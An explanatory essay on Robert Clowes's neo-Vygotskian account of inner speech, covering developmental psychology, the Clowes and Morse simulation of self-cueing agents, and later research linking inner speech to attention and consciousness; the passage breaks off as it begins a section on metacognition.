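# Robert Clowes on Inner Speech, Self-Regulation and Machine Consciousness

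## What is inner speech, and what problem did Clowes want it to solve?

Inner speech is silent talk to oneself in a natural language, the voice in the head that many people notice while they plan a journey or go back over an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) adds that it depends on a language the person has learned, such as English or American Sign Language, and that the person can often observe it by introspection, in a way that nobody else can. Private speech is talking to oneself aloud. Young children do it a great deal, and in one study that Morin (2009) describes in *Inner Speech and Consciousness*, 96% of adults said they sometimes did it too.

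Robert Clowes is a philosopher of cognitive science and a research fellow at IFILNOVA, the philosophy institute of NOVA University Lisbon. He received his doctorate from the University of Sussex in 2008. He developed his work on inner speech in three texts from his Sussex years. In *Scaffolding Cognition with Words* (2005), he and Anthony Morse described simulated agents that could hear their own words. In *Semiotic symbols and the missing theory of thinking* (2007), he stated the problem that such agents might help to solve. He extended the idea to consciousness in *A self-regulation model of inner speech* (2007).

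Clowes's thesis presents "a neo-Vygotskian theory of thinking and language internalisation", according to its subtitle in the CV register Ciência Vitae. The argument begins with a disagreement between Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, and Jean Piaget over why small children talk to themselves.

### Piaget and Vygotsky on private speech

Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, recorded children's talk in the 1920s and sorted it into two kinds. In socialised speech, the child asks, commands, threatens or informs somebody. In egocentric speech, a term Vygotsky later used too, the child keeps up a commentary on what he or she is doing and does not much care whether anyone listens. The modern name, private speech, has the advantage of not assuming Piaget's explanation. Egocentric speech made up 44 to 47% of the talk Piaget recorded from children in their seventh year, and he thought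 the figure must be much higher for younger children.

Piaget thought young children engage in private speech because they cannot yet adopt another person's point of view. In his view, this speech accompanies the child's activity without changing it, and dies away at seven or eight, when children begin to want to work with others.

Vygotsky reversed the order in *Thinking and Speaking*, which he wrote as a preface to the Russian edition of Piaget's first two books. He argued that children's earliest speech is already social. Later they begin to talk to themselves as they have been talking with other people, and this private speech eventually becomes silent inner speech. Vygotsky called the wider process internalisation, in which signs that people first use with each other become a means for individuals to control their own activity.

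To find out what provokes private speech, Vygotsky and his colleagues set up activities much like Piaget's and then added obstacles. A child who was about to draw would find that there was no paper, or no pencil of the right colour. The share of private speech in the children's talk almost doubled. One child, missing a blue pencil, decided aloud to use the red one and wet it so that it would darken and look blue. Another, aged five and a half, was drawing a streetcar when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken", picked up watercolours and painted a streetcar that had been in an accident. The remark plainly changed what he did next, which is hard to explain if private speech merely accompanies action. Vygotsky also noticed that children's remarks at first marked the end of an action or a turning point in it, but moved towards the beginning with development, where they could serve as a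 plan.

Piaget could still point out that private speech disappears. Vygotsky answered in *Thinking and Speech* (1934) that only the sound disappears. A three-year-old's private speech is hardly different from ordinary speech, but a seven-year-old's is much harder for an outsider to follow because the child leaves out the subject of the sentence and keeps only what is said about it. Adults at a tram stop do the same when they say "It's coming" without naming the tram. If private speech faded because the child was becoming more sociable, it should become more like social speech, but it becomes less like it. Vygotsky compared the child who falls silent to one who stops counting on his fingers but still counts in his head.

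Vygotsky wanted a more direct test, so he used a case where the two theories made opposite predictions. If private speech comes from a lack of socialisation, a child whom the experimenter cuts off from other people should produce more of it, because the child no longer has to adapt to a listener. If private speech is social speech that has only partly split off, the child should produce less. Vygotsky ran three series of experiments, each time first measuring a child's private speech in an ordinary group.

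| What the experimenters removed | How they did it | Private speech compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listeners who might understand | Companions who were deaf or spoke a different language | None in most cases; about an eighth in the rest |
| Company to talk alongside | Unfamiliar children, a table in the corner, or complete isolation | About a sixth |
| Ordinary speaking aloud | A large hall far from other children, an orchestra or other loud noise, or an order to whisper | A little under a fifth |

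So children talk to themselves less when they are less likely to be understood, which seems paradoxical if the talk is for themselves. Vygotsky argued that the child's speech already has two functions, communicating and guiding the child's own activity, but that the child has not yet separated them. A child talking through a problem assumes, without thinking about it, that everyone nearby understands. Private speech therefore still depends on the conditions of social speech and declines without them. Once the two functions are fully separate, the child can use speech to guide his or her own activity without a possible listener and without speaking aloud.

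I̶t̶ The first series is the most persuasive, because the children still had company and had lost only the likelihood of being understood.

The third is the weakest, because a child told to whisper would say less aloud under any theory. Vygotsky also gives his ratios without saying how many children took part. A share of total talk is an odd measure for a child sitting alone, because everything that child says is private. The philosopher Daniel Gregory has questioned the evidence that inner speech develops out of private speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes.

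Other parts of the account have held up better. Duncan and Pratt (1997) found considerable support in the literature for the claim that private speech increases with the difficulty of the task. In the studies Morin reviews, private speech peaks at three or four years of age, declines at six or seven and has almost disappeared by ten, while whispers and inaudible muttering increase, as one would expect if the speech were becoming internal. According to Sawyer's *Can Private Speech and Sociodramatic Play Promote Perspective Taking and Reduce Egocentrism?* (2024), Piaget conceded after Vygotsky's death that Vygotsky had been right about the origins, functions and development of this speech, but did not think this affected his own claim about children's egocentrism.

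There is also some evidence on how control passes from other people's words to the child's own. Alexander Luria, another Soviet psychologist, asked children to squeeze a rubber bulb on command. Morin reports that at one and a half to two and a half years, the experimenter's words could start the squeezing but not stop it, and the child's own words could do neither. By three or four, the experimenter's words could do both, while the child's own could start an action but not inhibit it. Children's own speech did not fully regulate their actions until about four and a half. Clowes's argument depends more on this order of events than on Vygotsky's ratios.

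### Do words take part in thinking?

A child might mutter instructions to herself and still do all her real thinking in some other medium. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held roughly this view. He argued that we think in an inner code, the language of thought (LOT) or "Mentalese", which is structured like a language but isn't one people learn from each other, such as English or Russian. On his view, we understand a sentence by translating it into this code, and we speak by translating back. Clowes and Morse sum up the position as "LOT for computation, Natural language for communication". If Fodor is right, inner speech can at most express a thought already formed in the inner code.

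The philosopher Andy Clark calls this the "pure translation" view. In *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (2006), he argued that words help thinking partly because they are also objects that a thinker can see, hear and attend to. In one of his examples, experimenters trained some chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another token with pairs of different ones. Even without the tokens present, these chimpanzees could then judge that two identical shoes and two identical cups showed the same relation, sameness, which chimpanzees without the training seem unable to do. The experimenters conjecture that the animal recalls an image of the token for each pair and then only has to notice that the two images match, which is easier than comparing the relations themselves.

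Clark's other main example is exact arithmetic. Most people can think about exactly ninety-eight things, even though they have no mental picture of ninety-eight that differs from their picture of ninety-seven. Following the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, Clark attributes this ability to the number word working together with a rough inborn sense of quantity. Studies of bilingual speakers and of patients with brain damage suggest that exact calculation, unlike estimation, draws on a particular language.

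A defender of Fodor could reply that the chimpanzee result is about plastic tokens, and that its explanation is a guess about what the animals imagine. They could also say that a word merely triggers the right expression in Mentalese, and that the thinking happens there. But if, as Clark proposes, hearing a word can push a person's thinking along a useful path, then producing the word oneself should be able to do so too. Clark describes self-directed inner speech this way, as an input signal that the thinker generates.

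Clowes is on Clark's side of this dispute. What he thought was missing was an account of how words ever get into that position.

### From naming things to thinking with words

In the early 2000s, robotics was the obvious place to look for one. Classical artificial intelligence had treated a symbol as a token that a program manipulates according to its shape. Critics complained that the connection between the token and the world came from the programmer and not from anything in the program. This is the symbol grounding problem. Luc Steels, who worked at the Free University of Brussels and at Sony's laboratory in Paris, and Paul Vogt, who wrote his doctoral thesis on communication between Lego robots, tackled it by having robots develop their own vocabulary.

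Steels, in *Intelligence with Representation* (2003), describes how these "language games" work. A population of software agents, sometimes thousands of them, takes turns using a few robot bodies, which may be Lego vehicles, movable cameras or Sony's robot dogs. Two agents meet in front of some objects, and the speaker tries to draw the hearer's attention to one of them by uttering a word. At first the agents have no shared words and no ready-made ways of dividing up what they see, so most games fail. After a failure, an agent may invent a word or refine its categories. Each speaker also scores each word by how well it has worked and prefers the successful ones. Successful words are therefore used more often, which makes them more successful, until one word for a given meaning replaces the others without a designer choosing the vocabulary or a central program enforcing it.

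The result is what Clowes and others call a semiotic symbol: a conventional sign that links a word form, a meaning (here, the agent's own category) and a thing in the world. Language games may well explain how a word gets its reference, but Clowes objected that the agents then use the word only to pick out the referent for another agent. The word does not help the agent remember where the object was, decide what to do with it or keep at a task. Clowes concluded in *Semiotic symbols and the missing theory of thinking* that the semiotic symbol, as researchers then understood it, could not explain what symbols do in cognition.

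Clowes and Morse had made the same complaint two years earlier. They counted Steels's work among the alternatives to Fodor, but objected that it shows how language can coordinate agents with one another, not how it could play the same role within a single agent. Ironically, a robot that sorts the scene into private categories and then attaches a word to the result for another agent's benefit behaves very much as Fodor would expect.

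This is slightly unfair to the language games, in which communication does change the agents' internal categories. Steels found that agents who do not interact typically end up with different categories, and that communication can bring those categories into line. Words therefore help to shape concepts as well as label them. Still, better-aligned categories help an agent to recognise things and talk about them. Discussing related simulations by Angelo Cangelosi, Clowes and Morse distinguish between signs that help an agent to categorise its surroundings and signs that reorganise what it does. They wanted to explain the second effect.

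Steels acknowledged this gap. He wrote that his results were "only the first part of the story", and that researchers still had to show how agents could use the representations that arise in communication for planning, thinking or memory. He also held that a representation is in the first place something that organises activity, and compared a word to a path that walkers wear across a lawn, or to a "left turn only" notice that serves the same purpose as a roadblock. In the language games, however, words organise very little activity beyond the game itself. Steels expected external representations to become internal at some point and form the basis of thinking. He had already proposed a model of the inner voice, but Clowes thought it gave the voice too small a role.

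Clowes went back to Vygotsky for the missing step. In Vygotsky's account, other people use the word "stop" to stop a child, and in time the child uses it to stop himself or herself, rather than first learning what the word refers to and later finding a use for it. The word already influences behaviour before it becomes private, so nobody needs to explain how an inert label comes to do so. To go beyond a suggestive account, one would need an agent that learns to act on other people's words, then produces those words for itself and does better at its task as a result.

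## What happened when simulated agents could hear their own words?

In 2005, Clowes and Morse built simulated agents that could hear their own words. Each agent moves a window that shows it part of a flat scene of geometric shapes. In each game, it has to find a shape, pick it up and carry it to the top, bottom, left or right of the screen. It receives a command word for one of these four destinations at the start and then at intervals.

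These agents use words supplied by the experimenters, much as a child takes up a language that other people already speak. The robots in Steels's language games, by contrast, invent their own words. Clowes and Morse adapted the design from Dario Floreano and colleagues, whose agents moved a similar window to tell circles from squares. The new agents had to rearrange what was in front of them rather than only label it.

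### Inside an agent

A small neural network controls each agent. At every time step it takes in 50 numbers and puts out 14. Every input connects directly to every output, with no hidden units, for a total of 700 connections. The agent's response to its inputs therefore depends entirely on the strengths of these connections.

Twenty-seven inputs carry the red, green and blue values in a three-by-three grid of visual cells. One becomes active when the agent is at the edge of the screen, five carry the command words, one shows whether the agent is holding a shape, and two give its position. The remaining 14 inputs copy the network's own outputs from the previous time step, which gives it a short memory. Five of the outputs are words, and nine are actions: moving the window in four directions, widening or closing it, grabbing, dropping, and switching between two ways of reading the colours.

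Clowes and Morse set the networks' connection strengths with a genetic algorithm, which tries out a population of networks, keeps the more successful ones, copies them with random changes and repeats this over many generations. An agent earned a point for every time step that a shape spent in the correct area. Its fitness, which determined its chances of being copied, was the product of its scores in the four kinds of game.

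Multiplying the scores penalizes an agent that neglects a direction. An agent that scores 30 each for up, down and left but only 1 for right has a total of 91 and a product of 27,000. An agent that scores 20 in every direction has a lower total, 80, but a product of 160,000, almost six times as high. An agent that never succeeds in one direction has a fitness of zero, however good it is at the others.

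All the agents could produce words, but only some could hear them. "Hearing" here means only that the program copies the agent's five word outputs onto the five inputs that carry the commands. Clowes and Morse call this re-entrance. In one group of agents, this loop was always on. In another, the agents had an additional output that turned the loop on or off. The control group had no loop and could act only on commands from outside.

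An invented game shows what the loop could do for an agent. Suppose a single word unit stands for the game's command, "up".

1. The command arrives while the window is over an empty patch near the bottom of the screen. The agent moves the window in search of a shape and also produces the word "up".
2. The command stops. The loop has copied the agent's own "up" to the command inputs, so the network receives the same signal as before and produces "up" again.
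3. The window passes over a shape and the agent grabs it. The inputs for "up" and for holding a shape are now both active, and together they make the agent move upwards.
4. The shape reaches the top. The agent keeps producing "up" and keeps the shape there, earning a point at each time step, until the next command comes.

An agent without a loop has blank command inputs from the second step onwards. By the time it finds a shape, it may have only its short memory to rely on for where the shape should go. Clowes and Morse describe the looped agents as self-cueing, meaning that when an agent produces a word, it triggers its own learned response to that word.

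### What Clowes and Morse found

Agents with a loop reached high fitness in far fewer generations than agents without one. They also did well in more kinds of game.

| Group | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| Loop with a switch | High scores in at least three directions and often all four, with a small dip at around generation 200 |
| Loop always on | High scores in at least three directions and often all four |
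| No loop | No reliably high performance |
| No loop, but extra memory units | Slightly better than no loop, and well below both groups with a loop |

Even the looped agents had difficulty mastering all four directions at once. In every group, an improvement in one direction usually made the agent worse at another. In the group with the permanent loop, this was still happening between generations 600 and 800.

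Agents that could switch the loop on or off mostly kept it off in early generations and on in later ones. Every agent with a switch that evolved for more than 1,000 generations used its loop. Clowes and Morse suppose that an agent's own words are only noise to it until it can respond properly to commands, and that they then become useful. They attribute the dip at around generation 200 to agents starting to use the loop.

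These results are tentative. Clowes and Morse do not say how many populations they evolved in each group, and they report no statistical tests. Simulated evolution depends a good deal on luck, so a difference between a few populations might not appear if the experiment were repeated. The fitness measure also magnifies differences, so that an agent a fifth better than another in each of the four directions has about twice its fitness. The scores for the separate directions are a better guide, and the looped agents score higher on those too.

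Clowes and Morse call the difference between the groups qualitative. But they also say that agents without a loop needed "prolonged evolution" to reach high fitness, which suggests that some of these agents could succeed but took longer to evolve. They had also hypothesised that reusing commands would help agents with tasks beyond their original abilities, but this remained untested because all the games they report were of the four kinds for which the agents had evolved.

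### Was it memory, wiring or language?

The obvious deflationary explanation is that the loop is just extra memory. An agent that keeps repeating "up" doesn't forget what it is supposed to be doing. *Towards a Vygotskyan Cognitive Robotics* (Mirolli and Parisi, 2011) presents the experiment as an example of language helping memory.

Clowes and Morse anticipated this. They gave the agents without a loop five more outputs and five more inputs to remember them with, which was more memory than the looped agents had. It helped only slightly, but they left out the data for lack of space. The comparison is not quite fair, because the additional units raise the number of connections from 700 to 1,045. The genetic algorithm then has many more connection strengths to get right, which could have cancelled out some of the benefit of a better memory.

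A better reason to doubt that memory capacity explains the result is that every agent, with or without a loop, already receives a copy of the words it has just produced. These words are among the 14 outputs that return as inputs at the next time step. An agent without a loop therefore has a record of its own "up", but the record arrives on different inputs from the command "up", and the connections from those inputs have not evolved to produce the right response. To use the record, agents would have to evolve a second set of connection strengths that does the same job as the 70 connections from the five command inputs. With a loop, the agent's own "up" arrives on the command inputs, whose connections already produce the right response.

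The loop probably helps because it lets the agent reuse connections that already work. This partly supports Clowes, since self-cueing is this kind of reuse. But it also makes the result less surprising, and it is unclear whether language matters much here. If the agents had evolved to obey coloured lights and could switch on the same lights themselves, the loop should have worked just as well. The "words" in the simulation have no grammar, the agents never combine them, and an output counts as the word "up" only because the experimenters wired it to the input for "up".

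Clowes could reply that this wiring represents something real about language. People can produce the words they understand, but they can't produce most of the other signals they respond to. A child who stops when her mother says "stop" can also say "stop" herself, whereas a driver who stops at a red light can't make the light turn red. A signal that anyone can both send and receive is well suited to self-cueing, even if it has no grammar. However, a child has to learn the match between hearing a word and saying it, while the simulated agents have it built in.

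Clowes and Morse report that the agents used the loop, but not which words they produced at which point in a game. Two simple tests would have made the case for self-cueing much stronger. One is to cut the loop in an agent that has already evolved and see whether it loses track of its task between commands. The other is to insert the word "left" into the loop during an "up" game and see whether the agent turns left. Clowes and Morse also examined the connections of several successful agents and found clear structural differences between those with and without a loop, but they do not describe them.

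The agents with a permanent loop did about as well as the agents with a switch, so most of the benefit seems to come from hearing one's own words rather than from deciding when to hear them. But an agent with a permanent loop can still control what it hears by producing no word, which may be why the switch added little.

Evidence from people fits the idea that self-directed words keep a goal active, as the agent's repeated "up" does in the invented game above. Psychologists can interfere with inner speech by having people repeat an irrelevant word during a task. Mirolli and Parisi cite several studies in which this made it harder for people to retrieve the task's goal. However, these studies can't show that inner speech works in people as it does in a network with 700 connections.

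### From generations to childhood

In 2007, Clowes drew on the simulation to divide internalisation into three stages. At first, a child completes an action that someone else's word began. Later, the child uses words to stabilise an activity already under way. Finally, the child uses words to regulate activity, including starting and redirecting it.

Clowes used a game described by Luria to explain how this begins. An adult asks a small child "Where is Lenin?", and the child finds Lenin's picture. The adult's question starts the search and the child finishes it, so at first the word controls an action that two people share. If the child later asks the question and looks for the picture alone, the same word connects two parts of the child's own activity. The child only needs to respond reliably to the question and does not need a definition of "where".

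The simulated agents fit the first two stages quite well. They carry out actions on command, and those with a loop can apparently keep an action going by repeating the command. They hardly reach the third stage, because the experimenters always choose the goal and an agent never has to set itself a new one or give one up. None of the four commands means "stop", so the simulation also leaves out the part of self-regulation that came last in Luria's rubber-bulb experiments.

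Clowes also predicted that if the dip at generation 200 came from agents starting to use their own words, children's performance should likewise get worse for a while when they begin to direct themselves with speech, then recover and improve. Psychologists call this a U-shaped pattern. For example, a child may correctly say "went", start saying "goed" after learning the rule for the past tense, and eventually return to "went".

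This prediction is useful because it could turn out to be false. If self-directed speech simply adds to what a child can already do, there is no reason to expect a dip. Luria's results suggest looking for one at the age when a child's own words can start an action but not stop it, because children who tell themselves not to do something might then do worse.

But the simulation gives only weak grounds for expecting the dip. The dip was small, and it distinguished the agents with a switch from those whose loop was always on. It is also puzzling as a product of evolution. A genetic algorithm selects agents by their current scores, regardless of any later improvement, so if turning on the loop lowered an agent's scores, agents that left it off should have had more descendants. Random variation in the scores might explain how the loop spread anyway, and Clowes and Morse say that scoring was variable.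 A child's situation is different because adults may encourage the child to persist with a method that doesn't work yet.

A more general difficulty is that internalisation takes place within a child's life, whereas the agents changed only from one generation to the next. No agent first learned to obey a command and then discovered that it could give the command to itself. The experimenters also kept giving commands throughout, instead of gradually withdrawing them as a parent or teacher withdraws scaffolding, the outside support that lets a learner do what it could not yet do alone. Clowes and Morse knew that this was a limitation and planned to put the agents' use of language into "a more explicitly developmental architecture".

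### Later simulations

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Several later writers cite it as an established result, and some claim more for it than it supports. Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, write that the experiments tested Clowes's self-regulation model, but he published that model two years after the experiments. Chella and Pipitone (2019), in *The inner speech of the IDyOT*, suggest looking for similar effects in IDyOT, Geraint Wiggins's model of thinking, but do not report doing so.

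Mirolli and Parisi published the most similar simulation in the same year as Clowes and Morse. Mirolli and Parisi's agents exchanged simple signals. When the agents also used the signals to remember what others had told them, the communication system evolved more easily and the agents did better. This supports the claim that a public signal can be useful in private, though again what it improves is memory.

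Another of Mirolli and Parisi's models is harder to explain in that way. They built a network with two parts, one that learned to respond to objects with suitable actions and one that learned to imitate words. They then trained the connections between the parts so that the network could name objects and understand their names. Afterwards, its internal responses to objects of the same kind were more alike, and its responses to different kinds were further apart, whether the word came from someone else or the network talked to itself, aloud or silently. The word did more here than help the network hold on to an instruction, but it only improved the network's categories, whereas Clowes and Morse wanted words to reorganise what an agent does.

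A robot at the University of Palermo comes nearer to that. As *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020) describes it, the robot sees an apple and produces the phrase "apple is a fruit", which it then takes in as if someone else had spoken. This leads it to expect an orange, and it starts looking for one.̶ 

The robot's own phrase therefore changes what it does next. In *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, however, the robot's designers wrote the rule that links apples to other fruit, so the example shows that such a loop can guide a search, but not that a robot would come to use one because it helps.

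Granato, Borghi and Baldassarre (2020) compared their model with human behaviour. In *A computational model of language functions in flexible goal-directed behaviour*, they built an agent that uses inner speech to alter its internal representations and gave it the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a rule for sorting cards and then notice when it changes. The agent reproduced data from human participants. Matching human data is a tougher standard than beating a control group of other agents, but it doesn't establish that inner speech was necessary. According to *A computational model of inner speech supporting flexible goal-directed behaviour in Autism*, a previous version without inner speech had already reproduced the differences between young adults, older adults and two groups of patients on the same test. Inner speech in the later version works partly by strengthening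 working memory, the short-term store people use during a task, and partly by providing motivation.

Jeffrey Queißer and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) also combined memory with self-directed speech. OIST's *AI learns better when it talks to itself* (2026) reports that they trained a system to "mumble" to itself, and that it generalised more easily across tasks when it had both the mumbling and a short-term memory. Clowes and Morse had hoped for generalisation to other tasks but did not test it.

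*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) describes agents that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. During training, the system learns to compress verbal descriptions of behaviour into short internal codes. When an agent acts alone, it starts with no inner speech. At regular intervals it generates a new code from what it has been doing, and the code guides its next actions. Clowes and Morse's agents could repeat a command somebody else gave them, whereas these agents produce guidance from their own behaviour.

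## How does inner speech shape conscious experience, on Clowes's account?

Clowes and Morse's agents used words to perform a task. In *A self-regulation model of inner speech*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Clowes made the more ambitious claim that inner speech helps to organise people's conscious experience. He argued for it by comparing his model with one by Steels, who had also fed a system's language back into the system, but for a different purpose.

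### An inner voice that checks grammar

The agents in Steels's language games quickly arrived at a shared vocabulary, but he had much more trouble getting them to develop grammar. As he describes in *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'* (2003), the breakthrough came when he turned to re-entrance, letting speakers run their own sentences through the system they used to understand others. They could do this before speaking or after a listener had failed to understand them.

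One experiment began with agents whose language had no prepositions, no case endings and no meaningful word order. An agent that saw a red block push a green one could say only "Push red block green block". A listener looking at the same scene can usually tell which block did the pushing. But suppose there were two pushes some time ago, one by each block, and the speaker wants to talk about one of them. A piece of grammar can then develop as follows:

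1. The listener fails to understand, so the speaker runs the sentence through its own comprehension system.
2. The system finds two interpretations, because either block could be the one that pushed.
3. The speaker adds a marker to show which block it was. If the marker were "ka" (an invented example), the sentence might become "Push red block ka green block".
4. The listener finds out which event the speaker meant, for instance through further communication, and infers that the marker settles what the original sentence left open.

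In Steels's simulations, populations of agents with these abilities developed a shared system of markers. The speaker already knows what it means to say, so it would have no reason to suspect an ambiguity unless it took the listener's role.

Steels thought that the human inner voice arose from the same kind of loop. He argued, against Fodor, that people can talk to themselves only because they first became able to talk with others. Once people could listen to themselves, they could try out how an idea sounds, rehearse a conversation, criticise their own thoughts or go back over a memory. Steels suggested that these uses might have formed the basis of a sense of self. Because people know how others talk, they can also imagine somebody else's side of a conversation.

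Against Steels's model, Clowes argues that inner speech does much more than check the grammar of sentences a person is about to say, and he gives it "a more broadly activity-structuring role". This is a little unfair to Steels, whose account includes rehearsal and self-criticism, which go well beyond grammar. But Steels treats them as later uses of a mechanism that exists for communication, whereas Clowes treats self-regulation as central.

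The two loops also produce different results. Steels's speaker interprets its own sentence when it hears it and can compare that interpretation with what it meant, while one of Clowes and Morse's agents moves upwards when it hears its own "up".

Steels's description of the inner voice fits Clowes's model better than it fits Steels's own. Steels observes that the voice jumps between topics and seldom produces well-formed sentences. Fragments offer little grammar to check, but they are enough for telling oneself what to do. Someone leaving the house, for example, may need only the word "keys". Steels could reply that he was explaining where the inner voice came from, and that people now use it for many purposes unrelated to its origin.

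### From words to attention to experience

In the abstract of the 2007 paper, Clowes links inner speech to consciousness through "the control of attention". His argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. People use inner speech to regulate what they are doing.
2. They do this partly by directing their own attention.
3. What people attend to affects what they experience and what the experience is like.
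4. Inner speech therefore helps to organise conscious experience.

In the abstract, Clowes states the first two premises and a version of the conclusion, that research on what inner speech does should be central to understanding "the development and qualitative character of human consciousness". He leaves the third premise implicit there, but without it the argument shows only that inner speech affects behaviour.

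On Clowes's account, inner speech can change how we experience our surroundings. Someone meeting a friend at a crowded station might say "red coat" to herself. Red things then stand out, and she hardly notices the people in blue. She also hears the words in her head, but that alone would be a trivial way for inner speech to affect consciousness.

There is good evidence that attention affects what people notice. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Attention may also change how things look. Marisa Carrasco and colleagues (2004) found that a striped patch seemed to have higher contrast when they drew people's attention to it, although other researchers suspect that attention changes people's judgements rather than what they see.

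Neither experiment varied inner speech. Carrasco and colleagues directed attention with a brief flash, and Simons and Chabris asked viewers to count passes. Many of those viewers presumably counted in their heads, so researchers could test the whole chain by giving viewers the same task, preventing some of them from using inner speech, and comparing what they notice. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports the separate links better than it supports the whole chain.

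Clowes argues that inner speech is important to the structure of human experience, which is compatible with a great deal of experience that has no words in it. His abstract doesn't claim that inner speech is necessary for consciousness, which would mean that babies, who have no language yet, could not experience anything. Nor does it claim that inner speech is sufficient, which would mean that anything that talked silently to itself would be conscious. His mention of development suggests an intermediate view, that people need inner speech to have the kind of consciousness adult humans typically have, but he doesn't commit himself to it in the abstract.

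### Does inner speech direct attention in adults?

One way to find out is to keep the inner voice busy with something else. In *The voice of self-control* (2010), Alexa Tullett and Michael Inzlicht had people do a Go/No-Go task, responding to one signal and holding back at another, while also doing a second task that was either verbal or spatial. Participants responded more impulsively when the second task was verbal. The spatial task is a useful control because it shows that the difference wasn't simply due to doing two things at once. The experiment also tested holding back an action, which Clowes and Morse's simulation left out.

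In another experiment, reported in *Stay Focused!*, Nedergaard, Skewes and Wallentin (2023) had participants wait for a black dot that appeared only once every one to three minutes. After responding to it, participants reported what they had been thinking when it appeared. The researchers predicted that people would react fastest if they had just been using inner speech about the task.

Their main analysis did not support this. People reacted faster when their thoughts were on the task, whether or not those thoughts were in words. A different statistical analysis gave the hypothesis more support. After inner speech about the task, reaction times varied less and the most typical reaction was quicker. A second experiment gave similar results. These findings give some support to Clowes's second premise, but the effect depends on the method of analysis. And because nobody told participants when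 to use inner speech, being alert might have led them to talk to themselves about the task, rather than the self-talk making them alert.

More generally, researchers do not yet know how different forms of inner speech are adapted to particular kinds of self-regulation, as Charles Fernyhough notes in his 2026 entry on inner speech in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Clowes's account needs some answer to this, since a clipped phrase like "red coat" and a long imagined argument with one's boss probably affect attention quite differently.

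### People who report little inner speech

If inner speech organises conscious experience, people who have very little of it should differ from others in some way. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) looked for differences in these people's abilities. They proposed the name anendophasia for the lack of an experience of inner speech.

The researchers started with 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, including whether they work through problems by silently talking them over with themselves. They recruited 47 of those who reported the most inner speech and 46 of those who reported the least. Both groups did four tasks.

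| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall five written words in order (dissimilar words) | 4.19 correct | 3.69 correct | Yes |
| Judge whether the names of two pictures rhyme (rhymes with different spellings, such as "drawer" and "door") | 84% correct | 78% correct | Yes |
| Alternate between adding and subtracting 3, with no cue | 95% correct | 93% correct | No |
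| Tell apart two silhouettes of the same kind of animal | Slower than for a cat and a dog | Slower than for a cat and a dog | No |

The arithmetic task is the most important for Clowes. To know whether to add or subtract next, participants had to remember which they had just done, much as Clowes and Morse's agents had to keep track of a command after it stopped. Self-cueing is an obvious way to do this. Earlier experiments reviewed by Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people are worse at switching between adding and subtracting while repeating an irrelevant word, unless a symbol or colour shows which to do. Yet people who reported little inner speech switched about as well and as fast as people who reported a lot.

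These findings are compatible if inner speech is useful for self-regulation but can be replaced by other methods. Someone who normally relies on it will struggle when an experimenter prevents them from using it, while someone who has never relied on it will have found another method. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest something similar.

Clowes could accept this, since he claims that inner speech organises experience but doesn't claim that only inner speech can. He could also point out that, in the memory and rhyming tasks, people with less inner speech who said they had talked aloud performed about as well as those with more. This suggests that speech helped whether it was silent or aloud, as one would expect if inner speech is private speech without the sound. But only 13 of the 46 people with less inner speech talked aloud in the memory task, and Nedergaard and Lupyan advise caution about such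 comparisons because their sample was too small to test them well. Talking aloud can't explain the arithmetic result either, because people with less inner speech talked aloud no more often than the others.

The silhouettes come closest to testing whether inner speech affects perception. People take longer to see that two pictures are different when both show cats than when one shows a cat and the other a dog, even if the two pairs look equally similar. If this happens because people silently name the animals, the effect should be weaker in those with little inner speech, but it was not. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that the effect may have nothing to do with language, or that the task may be too fast for inner speech to play much of a part. Clowes could appeal to the second explanation, because if inner speech works by steering attention over several seconds, it would not affect a judgement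 that takes less than one.

The study also has limits that favour his account. The less-inner-speech group reported little inner speech, but not necessarily none. The questionnaire measures what people notice about their own minds, so some participants may use inner speech without being aware of it. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium to large effects.

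More importantly, none of the four tasks measured what the participants' experience was like. In the questionnaires, people with more inner speech were much more likely to say that they went back over past conversations and rehearsed future ones. So inner speech seems to affect what occupies their minds, but this finding is nearly circular, since going over conversations in one's head is largely a form of inner speech. Clowes needs evidence that these people also experience other things differently, such as a street, a meal or a piece of music.

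### Thoughts without words

Even people with an inner voice don't use it all the time. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt (2008) gave students a device that beeped at random moments and asked them what they had been experiencing just before each beep. The students reported inner speech in about a quarter of the samples and a definite thought without words or images in about a fifth.

If these reports are right, conscious thought does not require inner speech at every moment. Clowes can allow this, because an instruction may direct attention for some time after the words have stopped, as when someone thinks "watch for the turning" and then drives on without further inner speech. The samples do not show how much of the wordless experience was directed by earlier inner speech in this way.

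The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different problem in *Do We Think in Inner Speech?* (2006). People often have a sense of what they are going to say before they say it, even silently. A woman called Melanie seems to have had a quite specific sense of this kind. Schwitzgebel argues that if her thought was complete before the sentence was, the sentence cannot be the medium of that thought. He takes seriously the doubts about whether such reports are accurate, but finds Melanie's plausible.

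This is a problem for anyone who holds that thinking consists of inner speech. It is less of a problem for Clowes, because on his account the words can affect what happens next. A man who has already decided to stop eating crisps may still say "stop" to himself, and may be more likely to put the packet away as a result. But if a wordless thought can be complete, it might also be able to direct attention, and then Clowes has to explain what the words add. His best answer is probably self-cueing, since people have already learned to respond to words.

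### Does inner speech help people know their own minds?

In *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan argues that no existing account successfully explains how inner speech helps with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Many philosophers and psychologists think that it does help. The idea is attractive because a silent sentence seems to turn a thought into something a person can hear and examine.

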